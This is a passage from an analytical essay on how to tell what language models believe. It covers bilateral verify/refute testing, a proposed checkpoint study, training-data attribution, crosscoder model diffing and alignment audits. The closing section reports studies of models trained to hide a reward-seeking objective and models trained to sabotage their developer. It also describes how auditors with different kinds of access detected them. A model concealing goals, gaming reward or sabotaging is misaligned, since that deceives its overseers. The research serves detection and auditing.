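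Good training methods may also erase the effects of the starting point. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) varied the size of the random starting weights in image classifiers. With a simple method and a low learning rate, accuracy on new images varied by 26.5 percentage points, even though every version had learned the training images almost perfectly. With a well-tuned standard method, the variation fell to zero. Developers of important models presumably use well-tuned methods, so experiments with crude ones may exaggerate path dependence.

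This is strong evidence of similar overall performance but weaker evidence of similar attitudes. The 100 BERT models also had nearly identical scores until someone tested them on sentences with the subject and object swapped. Das and colleagues measured accuracy, and two classifiers that are right equally often can make different mistakes. One reader of the Alignment Forum post notes that it is very hard to prove that two models are equivalent on basically all inputs.

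Low path dependence is most plausible for beliefs that affect the prediction of a lot of text. A model that placed Paris in Italy would predict thousands of documents less accurately, whatever its random seed. Training puts much less pressure on a belief that helps to predict only a few posts, and it may put none on a goal if a rival goal earns the same reward throughout training. Someone who had only the navigation assistant's training recipe could be fairly sure that the assistant believes Paris is in France. They should be less sure whether it believes that the Marsh Street bridge is closed, and even less sure what its goal is when it sends drivers another way.

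## Testing affirmation and denial separately at successive checkpoints

If an investigator asks the navigation assistant whether the Marsh Street bridge is closed and it answers "no", it may have learned from its training text that the bridge is open. But the text might also have contained nothing about the bridge, or conflicting reports, with the assistant favoring one side. The answer is the same in each case, although a thought log of the kind Chalmers proposes should have a different entry for each.

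One way to separate these cases is to ask whether the assistant can confirm that the bridge is closed and, separately, whether it can rule this out. Researchers have tried this on finished models. Asking both questions at every checkpoint could show when a model starts to affirm a claim, when it starts to deny it, and whether it ever does both at once. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a checkpoint study of this kind, so the one described below is a proposal.

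### Assertion, denial and Belnap's four values

On the traditional view, which goes back to Gottlob Frege, to deny a claim is just to assert its negation. Bilateralists hold that assertion and denial are equally basic. Ian Rumfitt defended this view in his 2000 paper "'Yes' and 'No'", arguing that understanding a claim requires knowing both when to assert it and when to deny it. *Weak Rejection* credits the logician Timothy Smiley with reviving bilateralism in 1996. It describes how he pictured the two acts, with a person asking themselves "Is it the case that A?" and answering either "Yes!" or "No!"

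Bilateral logics write $+A$ for asserting A and $-A$ for denying it. Simonelli emphasises in *There is a Logical Negation* that negation then switches between the two acts: anyone who may deny A may assert not-A, and anyone who may assert A may deny not-A. Under a further rule, which *Supposition* calls Incoherence, asserting and denying the same claim leads to absurdity.

Denying a claim is also different from having no opinion about it. *A Paradox of Rejection* describes assertion and denial as equally strong and says that both are incompatible with suspending judgement. Someone who has never heard of Marsh Street neither asserts nor denies claims about it. Being unable to deny a claim doesn't automatically entitle anyone to assert it. Rumfitt's logic lets us assert A if denying A would lead to absurdity, but *Some comments on Ian Rumfitt's bilateralism* presents a bilateral logic without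 that rule.

In 1977 Nuel Belnap reached a similar set of possibilities by imagining a computer that has to answer questions using information from several sources, which may contradict one another. The computer may have been told that a claim is true, that it is false, both, or neither. *On Many-logic modal structures and information-based logics* (2026) quotes Belnap's names for the first two values, "told true" and "told false". These values describe only what the computer has been told. If residents report that a bridge is closed and the council reports that it is open, the value of "the bridge is closed" is "both", whether or not the bridge is closed.

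In classical logic, a contradiction implies everything. From "the bridge is closed" we can infer "the bridge is closed or the moon is made of cheese", and if we add "the bridge is not closed", it follows that the moon is made of cheese. Belnap's logic blocks this inference, so contradictory claims about the bridge don't imply unrelated claims. It therefore suits a thought log better than classical logic, since a model's answers may well conflict somewhere. It also departs from Rumfitt, who treats asserting and denying the same claim as a mistake. Simonelli shows that a bilateral system can be combined with Belnap's four values.

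### Two prompts and a pair of answers

Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, turned these ideas into a test for language models. They give a model a question and a proposed answer. One prompt asks whether it can verify the answer, and a separate prompt asks whether it can refute it. The result is a pair $\langle u, v\rangle$, where

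$$u = \begin{cases} t & \text{if the model writes VERIFIED} \\ f & \text{if it writes CANNOT VERIFY} \\ e & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad v = \begin{cases} t & \text{if the model writes REFUTED} \\ f & \text{if it writes CANNOT REFUTE} \\ e & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The value $e$ is for unusable answers, for instance when a model ignores the instructions or the connection times out. There are nine possible pairs, and the four without an $e$ correspond to Belnap's values:

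| Pair | Can the model verify the claim? | Can it refute the claim? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\langle t, f\rangle$ | Yes | No | It affirms the claim |
| $\langle f, t\rangle$ | No | Yes | It denies the claim |
| $\langle t, t\rangle$ | Yes | Yes | Glut |
| $\langle f, f\rangle$ | No | No | Gap |

Allen and colleagues call this bilateral evaluation. They put each prompt to the model three times and take the majority answer.

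A gap doesn't always mean that the model lacks information. In an example from Allen and colleagues, a model can't verify the claim that America was discovered in 1492, because people had reached the Americas long before, and can't refute it, because the date is right from the point of view of European history. They describe this as incompleteness in the model's knowledge, but the model seems to have all the relevant facts, and the difficulty is over what "discovered" means.

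The prompts also elicit what the model says it can verify, which is slightly different from what it would assert or deny. People assert many things they couldn't verify, such as the year their grandparents married. Similarly, a model that answers "cannot verify" might still have a high credence in the claim and act on it. A pair of answers is therefore good but indirect evidence of the model's beliefs.

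### What the published tests found

Allen and colleagues made two sets of 400 claims. One set came from GPQA, a collection of difficult questions by experts in biology, physics and chemistry, and the other from SimpleQA, which has short factual questions on subjects such as art, politics and sport. Half of the proposed answers in each set were right and half were wrong. (GPT-4o Mini, one of the models in the test, also wrote the wrong answers for SimpleQA.)

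The tests, run in the first half of 2025, covered three larger models (Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and three smaller ones (Llama 4 Scout, GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku). None of these models is current any more, so the exact rates may not apply to newer ones.

For comparison, they asked each model simply whether the answer was true or false. They scored both methods by macro F1, a measure of accuracy that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. A perfect score is 1, and guessing scores about 0.5. For bilateral evaluation, they counted only the claims that a model clearly affirmed or denied.

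| Claims | Models | Score with one question | Score with two questions | Share of claims affirmed or denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Larger | 0.633 | 0.699 | 59% |
| GPQA | Smaller | 0.559 | 0.608 | 50% |
| SimpleQA | Larger | 0.657 | 0.736 | 58% |
| SimpleQA | Smaller | 0.570 | 0.624 | 50% |

On average, asking two questions raised the score by 0.062, but the models' answers left about 46 per cent of the claims without a clear verdict. Asking two questions also took roughly twice as much time and text.

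The improvement is real but hard to interpret, because almost any method will do better if it can skip the claims that are hard for it. A fairer comparison would let the single-question method skip just as many, starting with those where the model was least confident. Allen and colleagues' claim that their findings empirically validate Rumfitt's position seems too strong. Rumfitt's theory is about what it takes to understand a claim, and skipping hard cases can improve a score whether or not that theory is right.

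In the paper's summary, about 30 per cent of the results were gluts for both model sizes and both sets of claims. Gaps made up about 11 per cent for the larger models and 20 per cent for the smaller ones. These figures are approximate, because the paper's detailed results don't average to the same numbers. For the smaller models on GPQA, for example, the detailed results give 37 per cent gluts and 7 per cent gaps.

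The detailed results also depend heavily on the prompt. Allen and colleagues used three styles. Direct prompts ask only for a verdict, step-by-step prompts tell the model to build a case first, and a third version adds worked examples. Averaged over the six models, the rates were as follows.

| Prompt style | GPQA gluts | GPQA gaps | SimpleQA gluts | SimpleQA gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11% | 14% | 8% | 29% |
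| Step by step | 49% | 2% | 44% | 11% |
| Step by step, with examples | 40% | 3% | 31% | 12% |

One of the paper's main findings is that gluts are significantly more common than gaps, although gaps are more common with the direct prompts.

The differences between model families also depend on the benchmark. On SimpleQA with step-by-step prompts, the two GPT models gave gluts for 59 per cent of claims and almost no gaps, while the two Llama models gave gluts for 53 per cent. The two Claude models gave gluts for 20 per cent and gaps for 30 per cent, which Allen and colleagues interpret as greater caution. But on GPQA, with the same style of prompt, the glut rates were 53 per cent for GPT, 48 for Claude and 45 for Llama, and no family had many gaps. Even on SimpleQA, the two Claude models differed widely, with Haiku giving gaps for 47 per cent of claims and Sonnet for 14 per cent.

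Allen and colleagues also use the word "glut" for conflicts between a model and a database. They built a set of 228 statements about medicines, including some deliberately false rules, such as one stating that benzodiazepines are not addictive. A reasoning program derived 712 further statements, and the combined system found 92 gluts. In a typical glut, the program had derived that Valium is not addictive, which GPT-4o refuted and could not verify. GPT-4o's own answers were consistent, so this kind of glut isn't evidence that a model has conflicting beliefs.

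### How to repeat the test during training

A checkpoint study needs a model with many saved checkpoints and searchable training data. The K2-Horizon models are promising candidates because the K2 Team documented their training thoroughly.

The researchers would first choose claims by whether the training text supports or contradicts them. A set of 400 might include 100 claims that the text consistently supports, 100 that it consistently contradicts, 100 that it supports in some places and contradicts in others, and 100 that it never mentions. If the test works as intended, a finished model should mostly affirm the first group, deny the second and show gaps for the fourth. If gluts reflect conflicts in the training text, they should occur mostly in the third group.

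The prompts also have to work for models that can't yet follow instructions. A checkpoint from early pre-training has learned only to continue text, so telling it to conclude with one of two phrases may have no effect. In *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested sixteen open models, including some not trained as chatbots. Their prompt gives a statement, lists lettered options such as "The statement is true", and ends with the unfinished sentence "The final answer is". They take whichever letter the model assigns the highest probability as the next token.

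This always produces an answer, even from a model that has no idea what the letters are for. A checkpoint study should keep a way to record failure. Let $p_Y$ and $p_N$ be the probabilities that the model gives to the "yes" and "no" letters in answer to the verification question. A reasonable rule would be

$$u = \begin{cases} e & \text{if } p_Y + p_N < 0.5 \\ t & \text{if } p_Y + p_N \geq 0.5 \text{ and } p_Y > p_N \\ f & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

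with the same rule for $v$. If an early checkpoint gives "yes" a probability of 0.02 and "no" 0.01, the rule records an unusable answer instead of a weak affirmation. Asking every question twice with the letters swapped, and averaging, would cancel out any preference for a particular letter.

This requires little computation. With 400 claims, two questions, five wordings, both orders of the letters and 40 checkpoints, the test takes 320,000 single-token predictions.

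The third step is to record how each claim moves from one checkpoint to the next. Comparing totals isn't enough, because a model could have 50 gluts at each of two checkpoints without any claim being a glut at both. There are twelve possible moves among the four values. *A Four-Valued Graph Model for Conflict Resolution* (2026) describes two ways of ordering Belnap's values, one of which, the knowledge order, is useful for sorting the moves. It puts "neither" at the bottom, "true" and "false" in the middle, and "both" at the top. Five moves go up, such as from a gap to affirming the claim, or from affirming it to a glut. In each of these, the model gains at least one answer and loses none. The five reverse moves go down, and the other two switch directly between affirming and denying.

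If the assistant first read that the bridge had closed and later that it had reopened, it might start by neither affirming nor denying the closure (a gap), then affirm it, then both affirm and deny it (a glut), and finally only deny it. If the checkpoints were widely spaced, the researchers might miss the glut and record a direct switch from affirming to denying.

Some claims will appear to move between checkpoints only because of noise. If each of the two answers had a 5 per cent chance of flipping at random, nearly 10 per cent of claims would appear to move between any two checkpoints. Researchers can estimate the real figure by comparing checkpoints only a few training steps apart, since the model has had almost no chance to learn between them. They should also test several checkpoints around each point of interest, since Wen and colleagues found large swings in how models answer questions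 about surprising truths.

The last step is to compare the moves with the training data. For each stretch between two checkpoints, the researchers count the passages that support a claim and those that contradict it. If conflicting text causes gluts, a claim that the model already affirms should become a glut more often after a stretch with contradicting passages than after one that doesn't mention the claim. To test the cause more directly, they could restart training twice from the same checkpoint, once with the contradicting passages and once without them.

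### An invented example

Two imaginary models, Alder and Birch, have each answered both questions about the same 400 claims at three checkpoints. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Model and checkpoint | Affirms | Denies | Gluts | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, early | 40 | 40 | 260 | 60 |
| Alder, middle | 100 | 100 | 170 | 30 |
| Alder, final | 140 | 130 | 120 | 10 |
| Birch, early | 70 | 60 | 20 | 250 |
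| Birch, middle | 190 | 170 | 20 | 20 |
| Birch, final | 140 | 130 | 120 | 10 |

The finished models have identical totals, including a glut rate of 30 per cent. But their 120 gluts have different origins, as we can see by looking up the same claims at the middle checkpoint.

| Result at the middle checkpoint | Alder's final gluts | Birch's final gluts |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmed | 0 | 54 |
| Denied | 0 | 46 |
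| Glut | 112 | 20 |
| Gap | 8 | 0 |

Alder began by answering "yes" to both questions about most claims and gradually learned to answer "yes" to only one. Its remaining gluts are probably claims for which it hasn't learned this yet. By the middle of training, Birch answered "yes" to only one question for 100 of its 120 gluts, and it later began answering "yes" to the other as well.

The training data could help explain what happened to Birch. Perhaps the later text contradicted those 100 claims in particular. Or perhaps the last stage was post-training that rewarded the model for agreeing with users, in which case the new gluts should have little to do with what the training text contains about each claim.

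This history would clearly support the explanatory claim, because the final totals don't show why either model has so many gluts. It is weaker evidence of what the models believe *now*. As with leftover structures, it mainly helps in choosing tests for the finished models. For Birch, an investigator might quote the later sources in the prompt and see whether the model drops its earlier answer. For Alder, a better test would be whether the model says "yes" to claims it can't know anything about.

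The difference might matter more to someone who accepts the constitutive claim. If Birch learned to deny a claim by training on reports that contradicted it, that training shaped the denial to fit the reports. If Alder answers "yes" to every question, its second "yes" was not a response to anything about the bridge. A teleosemanticist could therefore say that Birch has two conflicting beliefs about the bridge and that Alder has at most one, even if the two models give the same answers.

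### Gluts that come from agreeing with everything

The most serious worry about this test is that a glut may just be a habit of giving the answer the prompt seems to favor. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* argues more generally that a model asked about its beliefs probably produces an answer that is reasonable in light of its training, rather than retrieving a stored record of them.

Allen and colleagues' detailed results show strong signs of such a habit. With the step-by-step prompts, GPT-4o Mini marked 97.5 per cent of the GPQA answers as refutable, although half were right. A model that refutes almost everything will produce a glut nearly every time it also verifies something.

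A simple calculation helps here. If a model's two answers had nothing to do with each other, its glut rate would be about

$$P(u = t) \times P(v = t).$$

GPT-4o Mini verified 57.3 per cent of the same claims and refuted 97.5 per cent. If the two judgements were independent, it would both verify and refute 55.9 per cent of the claims. The actual rate was 55.5 per cent, so these gluts contain almost no information about which claims the model finds contradictory. With the direct prompts, GPT-4o verified 44 per cent of the GPQA answers and refuted 43 per cent. The expected glut rate is 19 per cent, but the actual rate was 8 per cent, which is consistent with a model that tends not to refute claims it verifies. A checkpoint study should report the expected and actual glut rates at every checkpoint.

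Asking about the negation of each claim can expose an agreeable model when the claim has a clear verdict, since a model that affirms "the bridge is closed" should deny "the bridge is not closed". It doesn't work for gluts, because in Belnap's logic the negation of a claim with the value "both" also has the value "both". A model with a real conflict and a model that agrees with everything would therefore give the same four answers.

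A better method is to use two questions for which "yes" means opposite things, such as "Can you rule out that the bridge is closed?" and "Does it remain possible that the bridge is closed?" A model that just tends to agree will say "yes" to both, even though the answers contradict each other. A model that has learned conflicting things about the bridge but understands the questions should say "yes" to only one.

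Claims about invented things provide another control. Dies and colleagues used statements such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", whose names shouldn't appear in any training text. A model has no basis for verifying or refuting these, so gluts on them are probably due to habit. Suppose the model gives gluts for a share $h$ of the invented claims and a share $g$ of the real ones. If the habit is equally strong for both, the share of the remaining real claims that show a conflict is

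$$c = \frac{g - h}{1 - h}.$$

With $g = 0.30$ and $h = 0.20$, for example, $c$ is only 0.125. The assumption is questionable because a model may agree more readily when it knows nothing about a subject, which would make $c$ too low. The invented claims also need separate prompts, because they can affect how a model judges other claims. When Dies and colleagues put 100 invented statements in front of a true one, some models withdrew acceptance of more than a third of the true statements they had previously accepted.

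Researchers can also show a model its own two answers and ask which one it stands by. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models, including some from the K2-Horizon family, on a related kind of conflict, using sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", which could be true but which nobody can sensibly assert. Most of the models judged these sentences less sensible than ordinary ones, as people do. So a finished model may well notice a conflict between its two answers when it sees them together, even if it gave them in response to separate prompts. If it immediately drops one of them, the glut was probably shallow.

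### Rates that change with the wording

The step-by-step prompts strongly encourage gluts. The verification prompt tells the model that its goal "is not to find fault", and the refutation prompt tells it to build a case against the answer. A debater could follow both instructions without holding contradictory beliefs. Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that models are sensitive to this sort of difference between saying something as part of a task and asserting it. With reasoning switched on, the models were 53 percentage points more likely to accept sentences of the "It is raining" type when a pupil was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet than when the speaker was asserting it.

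GPT-4o's glut rate on GPQA rose from 8 per cent with direct prompts to 50 per cent with step-by-step prompts, although its weights did not change. The instructions must therefore have caused most of the increase, whereas Allen and colleagues attribute gluts to contradictions in what a model has learned. Thinking for longer may also have revealed some real contradictions.

The answer format can have just as large an effect. In *Breaking the Chains of Probability* (2026), Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache asked four GPT models to score how true, how false and how indeterminate a statement was, each from 0 to 1. The three scores added up to more than 1 in 66 of 100 answers, which they interpret as a richer picture of the models' uncertainty. This couldn't happen when they told the models to make the scores add up to 1. However, three random numbers between 0 and 1 add up to more than 1 five times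 out of six, so the result isn't much evidence of conflict.

The obvious control is to use the same several wordings at every checkpoint. Zheng and colleagues asked each question in five ways and averaged the answers. A checkpoint study could do the same, and count a claim as moved only if it moves under at least four of the five wordings. It should also report the rates for each wording separately, because the average would hide the most important result if gluts increased during training under one wording and decreased under another.

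Different checkpoints may interpret the same wording differently. In *Neither True nor False*, Nakshbandi, An and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models cases such as a trial in which three of five patients improved. Most adults would say that neither "the patients improved" nor "the patients didn't improve" is quite true or false. On average, the models answered "neither" to both sentences in only 5 per cent of cases, and most often called the negative sentence false. When the researchers explained the rule in the prompt, one model's rate rose from 1 to 56 per cent, while another model called both sentences false in 99 per cent of cases. If checkpoints of one model differ as much as these models do, one checkpoint could answer "neither" to both sentences and the next could call both false, even though what the model knows hasn't changed. Including some cases like the drug trial, where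 the prompt supplies all the facts, would help researchers notice this.

Checking a model's activations depends less on wording than checking its answers. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) trained probes to sort statements into true, false and neither. In sixteen open models, they found that truth and falsehood are encoded asymmetrically, with a third signal distinct from both. The asymmetry supports testing affirmation and denial separately. Researchers could train such a probe at each checkpoint, as Ravfogel and colleagues did with a simpler one, and see whether gaps in the answers match the "neither" signal. The probe would be less useful for checking gluts because it has no category for "both".

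### Unusable answers at early checkpoints

In Allen and colleagues' tests, the value $e$ never occurred in 14,400 evaluations. All six models were finished chatbots, and the prompts told them exactly how to end their answers. Allen and colleagues expect unusable answers to be more common with smaller models that are worse at following instructions. Early checkpoints are likely to be even worse at this, so $e$ could easily be the most common value in the first part of a study.

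Leaving out the unusable answers would distort the results. Suppose an early checkpoint gives usable answers for only 50 of the 400 claims, and affirms 40 of them. Reporting that it affirms 80 per cent of claims would make it look more opinionated than a finished model. Those 50 claims may also be unusual, perhaps because they are about very famous people. Researchers should therefore report $e$ as a separate category and keep all 400 claims in every total.

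Researchers can test whether a checkpoint lacks the knowledge or just can't handle the question format by putting the answer in the prompt. For example, two separate prompts might both say that the Harrow Lane bridge closed on Monday. One then asks whether the model can confirm that the bridge is closed, and the other asks whether it can rule this out. A model that can handle the format should get both right without any prior information about Harrow Lane. If a checkpoint does no better than chance on 50 such items, its answers about Marsh Street are uninformative, even when they are usable. Researchers can therefore track the model's gluts and gaps only from the first checkpoint that passes this test.

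Researchers may also be tempted to change the prompt format when post-training begins, because chatbots take conversations as input while earlier checkpoints take plain text. Any jump in gluts could then come from the new format or the new training. To separate the two, they should use both formats on the last checkpoint before post-training and the first one after it. If the jump appears only when the format changes, the new training didn't cause it.

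## Whether access to training data and earlier versions helps investigators

Outsiders usually can't run a study like this on the most advanced models, because the developers keep the checkpoints and training text private. How much this limits them depends on what an investigator could find with training records but would miss with only the finished model. The evidential claim therefore matters in practice, and researchers have begun to test it.

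### Tracing a belief to its training text

Suppose an investigator has the navigation assistant's weights and all its training text, and wants to know why it believes that the Marsh Street bridge is closed. A text search would find the posts that mention the bridge, but wouldn't show which of them led to the belief. The most direct test is to remove one post, train the model again and see whether the belief changes. Repeating this for millions of posts would take too much computation, so researchers estimate the effect of removing each post instead. This is called training-data attribution.

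The classic method, the influence function, comes from the statistics of the 1970s. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, begin by giving every training text its own importance $\beta_i$ in the total loss:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_i \beta_i\, \ell_i(\theta)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on text $i$, and every $\beta_i$ is normally 1. Setting $\beta_i$ to 0 would remove text $i$. The influence of text $i$ on a quantity $\phi$ is the rate at which $\phi$ changes as $\beta_i$ rises slightly above 1. In the bridge example, $\phi$ could be the model's loss on the sentence "The Marsh Street bridge is closed", which is low if the model assigns that sentence a high probability.

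The calculation assumes that training has reached a minimum $\theta^*$, where the gradient of the total loss is zero. Raising $\beta_i$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ moves the minimum by $\Delta\theta$, and to a good approximation

$$H\,\Delta\theta + \varepsilon\,\nabla \ell_i(\theta^*) = 0.$$

The matrix $H$, called the Hessian, describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. Solving for $\Delta\theta$ and multiplying by the effect of the weights on $\phi$ gives

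$$\text{IF}(i, \phi) = -\nabla\phi(\theta^*)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i(\theta^*).$$

The formula takes the direction in which the post pulls the weights, adjusts for how easily the weights move in each direction, and measures how much that movement changes $\phi$. A negative result means that giving the post more importance would make the sentence about the bridge more probable.

The formula is hard to use because it requires $H^{-1}$, the inverse of the Hessian. The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with a billion weights it has $10^{18}$ entries, far too many to compute and invert directly. Usually the inverse doesn't exist. With only one weight, the formula would be $-\phi'\ell_i'/H$. If $\phi' = 2$ and $\ell_i' = 3$, the influence is $-1$ when $H = 6$, $-100$ when $H = 0.06$, and undefined when $H = 0$. Neural networks have many directions in which the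 weights can move without changing the loss, and in each of them the formula divides by zero. Researchers often avoid this by adding a small constant to the Hessian, but then the answer depends partly on the constant.

Kreer and colleagues avoid the Hessian by considering many slightly different versions of the trained weights. They draw these versions from the distribution

$$p(\theta) \propto \exp\left(-\sum_i \ell_i(\theta) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\lVert \theta - \theta^* \rVert^2\right),$$

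which favours weights that predict the training text well and stay close to $\theta^*$. To draw from it, they repeatedly nudge the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, pull them back towards $\theta^*$ and add some random noise. For each version they record the loss on the post and the loss on the sentence. The Bayesian influence function is the negative covariance of the two:

$$\text{BIF}(i, \phi) = -\text{Cov}\big(\ell_i(\theta), \phi(\theta)\big)$$

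If the versions that are bad at predicting the post also tend to be bad at predicting the sentence about the bridge, the covariance is positive and the post counts as support for the sentence.

To test the method, Kreer and colleagues retrained small image classifiers on random parts of their data and compared the results with the method's predictions. It did about as well as EK-FAC, a leading approximation to the classic formula, but did worse on a tiny language model. For the largest models they timed, which had billions of weights, it was about a hundred times faster, but they couldn't feasibly retrain those models to check the predictions.

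The amount of computation also grows with the amount of text, because every version of the weights has to process every passage whose influence the investigator wants to know. Kreer and colleagues used 2,000 versions in the speed test. Using that many on all the pre-training text of a large model would mean processing trillions of tokens 2,000 times. An investigator would have to shortlist passages first, perhaps by searching for the bridge's name, and could miss an influential passage that never mentions it. Other methods trace a text's influence through the steps of training, but they need several saved checkpoints.

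### Causes that are not reasons

If a standing belief arose during training, reason logging has nothing to link it to. Attribution could fill this gap by identifying the training texts that most influenced the belief. An entry might read, "Judgment: the Marsh Street bridge is closed. Most influential texts: a post from March and eleven copies of it."

A text can influence an answer without giving the model a reason for it, though. In a language model with 2.8 billion weights, Kreer and colleagues found strong links between words and their translations, such as "She" and "elle", and between "3" and "three". A report about some other closed bridge might therefore rank highly because it uses similar words. And if four thousand websites copied a hoax, each copy might have almost no influence, because removing it would leave 3,999 others, so an investigator looking for one decisive post would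 not find it.

Reasons also differ from other causes in how a believer treats them. A driver who thinks the bridge is closed because of a neighbour's post has grounds to reconsider if the post turns out to be a hoax. An investigator can test the assistant by telling it that the post was a hoax and checking whether it becomes less confident. In a similar test, Slocum and colleagues told models that their fine-tuning had included a false claim, and most of the implanted beliefs barely weakened. This suggests that the documents had caused the beliefs without continuing to serve as reasons for them. The result isn't conclusive, because people also hold on to beliefs after the original evidence has been discredited.

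Attribution mainly supports the explanatory claim, but it might also help identify a belief. If the most influential texts were council notices, bus diversions and complaints about the detour, that would be some evidence that the assistant had formed a belief about the bridge. If they all contained the same stock phrase, the assistant would more likely have learned only the phrase.

### Comparing two versions of a model

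An investigator with an earlier version of a model can look for what changed instead of trying to describe everything in the new one. Researchers call this model diffing. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compares it to how programmers review the lines that changed between two versions of a program.

The simplest method compares only the models' answers, so outsiders can use it on commercial chatbots. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave both models in a pair the same 1,000 requests from real users. They had a language model describe how each pair of answers differed, then grouped similar descriptions. With two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, they found several undocumented changes in style. The newer version used tables in 13.9 per cent of its answers, up from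 0.7 per cent in the older one.

In a harder case, other researchers had fine-tuned a model to assume that its user was a woman, which is closer to a belief. Kempf and colleagues didn't detect the assumption because the model never expressed it in its answers to those requests. They think someone with access to the model's internals could plausibly have found it. A thought log should include an assumption like this.

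Comparing internals is harder than comparing answers. A sparse autoencoder gives researchers a dictionary of the features in one model's activations, but dictionaries built separately for two checkpoints may not match up. A crosscoder solves this by building one dictionary for both. If $x_c$ stands for the activations of checkpoint $c$ on some token, the crosscoder combines the activations of all the checkpoints into one list of feature strengths $f$, then tries to rebuild each checkpoint's activations from that list:

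$$f = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c W^{c}_{\text{enc}}\, x_c + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_c = W^{c}_{\text{dec}}\, f + b^{c}_{\text{dec}}$$

The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Researchers train the crosscoder to make each $\hat{x}_c$ close to $x_c$ while using as few features as possible at a time. Each feature $i$ has a separate output vector $W^{c}_{\text{dec},i}$ for each checkpoint, and for two checkpoints the lengths of these vectors give the ratio

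$$r_i = \frac{\lVert W^{2}_{\text{dec},i} \rVert}{\lVert W^{1}_{\text{dec},i} \rVert + \lVert W^{2}_{\text{dec},i} \rVert}.$$

A value near 0 means the feature belongs mostly to the earlier checkpoint, a value near 1 means it belongs mostly to the later one, and a value of 0.5 means they share it equally.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used crosscoders to follow how three language models learned to match verbs to their subjects. A feature can be present without affecting the model's choice of verb, so they also estimated how much removing each one would change that choice. The table gives some results for a Pythia model with a billion weights. Each row divides a feature's effect among three checkpoints, identified by how much text the model had trained on.

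| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words ending in "-ans", such as "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early features tended to respond to particular words or parts of words, and later ones to broader categories. The comparison shows when a feature began to matter, which is useful for the explanatory claim but much less so for finding beliefs, because these features are closer to concepts than to propositions.

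Ordinary crosscoders tend to miss features that exist in only one model, since shared features help rebuild both models' activations. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved some of the crosscoder's features for each model. They found a feature controlling agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's narratives in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and one for American exceptionalism in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Strengthening either feature changed the model's answers as expected. The two models come from different companies and have different designs, so a comparison can be informative even when the investigator has no earlier version of a model. However, reserving features also produced more false alarms in tests on artificial data.

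Investigators can more easily attribute differences to training when they can compare a model with an earlier version. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports finding the effects of fine-tuning in all ten test models, while an earlier kind of crosscoder found them in six. Developers can also compare many stages of one training run. According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to track how behaviour associated with recognising tests emerged.

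### Audits with different kinds of access

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes the best-known test of whether investigators can find a hidden goal. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue high scores from the network that rates its answers, even by unwanted means, and to conceal that goal. One symptom was that it recommended bottled water too often. Four teams who had not been told the goal investigated the model, and three found it.

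The three successful teams had the model's weights and its training data, while the fourth could only question the model. This suggests that fuller access helps, but we can't tell how much the data helped apart from the weights, because every team had both or neither. Differences in skill could also explain the result, and nobody can repeat the game with the same people once they know the answer.

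AI agents can play repeatedly because each run starts with no memory of the last. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools solved the same game in 13 per cent of attempts. It often fixated on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 per cent. The researchers found that interpretability tools and searching the training data by meaning were both key to winning.

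This is better evidence that training data can help investigators who already have the weights, but it comes from one model, and the researchers tested the agent on a game they had also used to develop it. The training data may also have been unusually helpful. Marks and colleagues implanted the objective partly by training the model on documents written for that purpose, so a good search could lead almost straight to it, whereas few unwanted goals will come with documents that describe them.

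*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) compares different kinds of access more directly. It tests whether an AI auditor can tell when a customer has fine-tuned a model for harmful purposes. The auditor examined eight harmful and five harmless models in 20 separate audits each, giving a risk score from 0 to 10 in every audit. The table shows the chance that a harmful model gets a higher score than a harmless one, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 0.5.

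| What the auditor could do | Score |
|---|---|
| Question the model from before fine-tuning and the one from after | 0.563 |
| Run a standard safety test | 0.761 |
| Read examples from the fine-tuning data | 0.849 |
| Question both models and read the data | 0.788 |
| Question both, read the data and adapt the safety test to it | 0.865 |

Reading the data was far more useful than questioning the models. Much of its value came from suggesting what to test, as checkpoints did in the earlier examples of leftover structures. But some harmful datasets looked innocent when the auditor read only a few examples, and the auditor scored worse on average when it could question the models as well as read the data. It couldn't examine activations, so the experiment doesn't show how access to data compares with access to weights. The datasets were also tiny compared with pre-training data.

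Later audits have focused on what investigators can do without training data. In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues reported in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* that a person working with an AI agent had identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and cleared two harmless ones. The developers hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, which presumably made these models much easier to catch.

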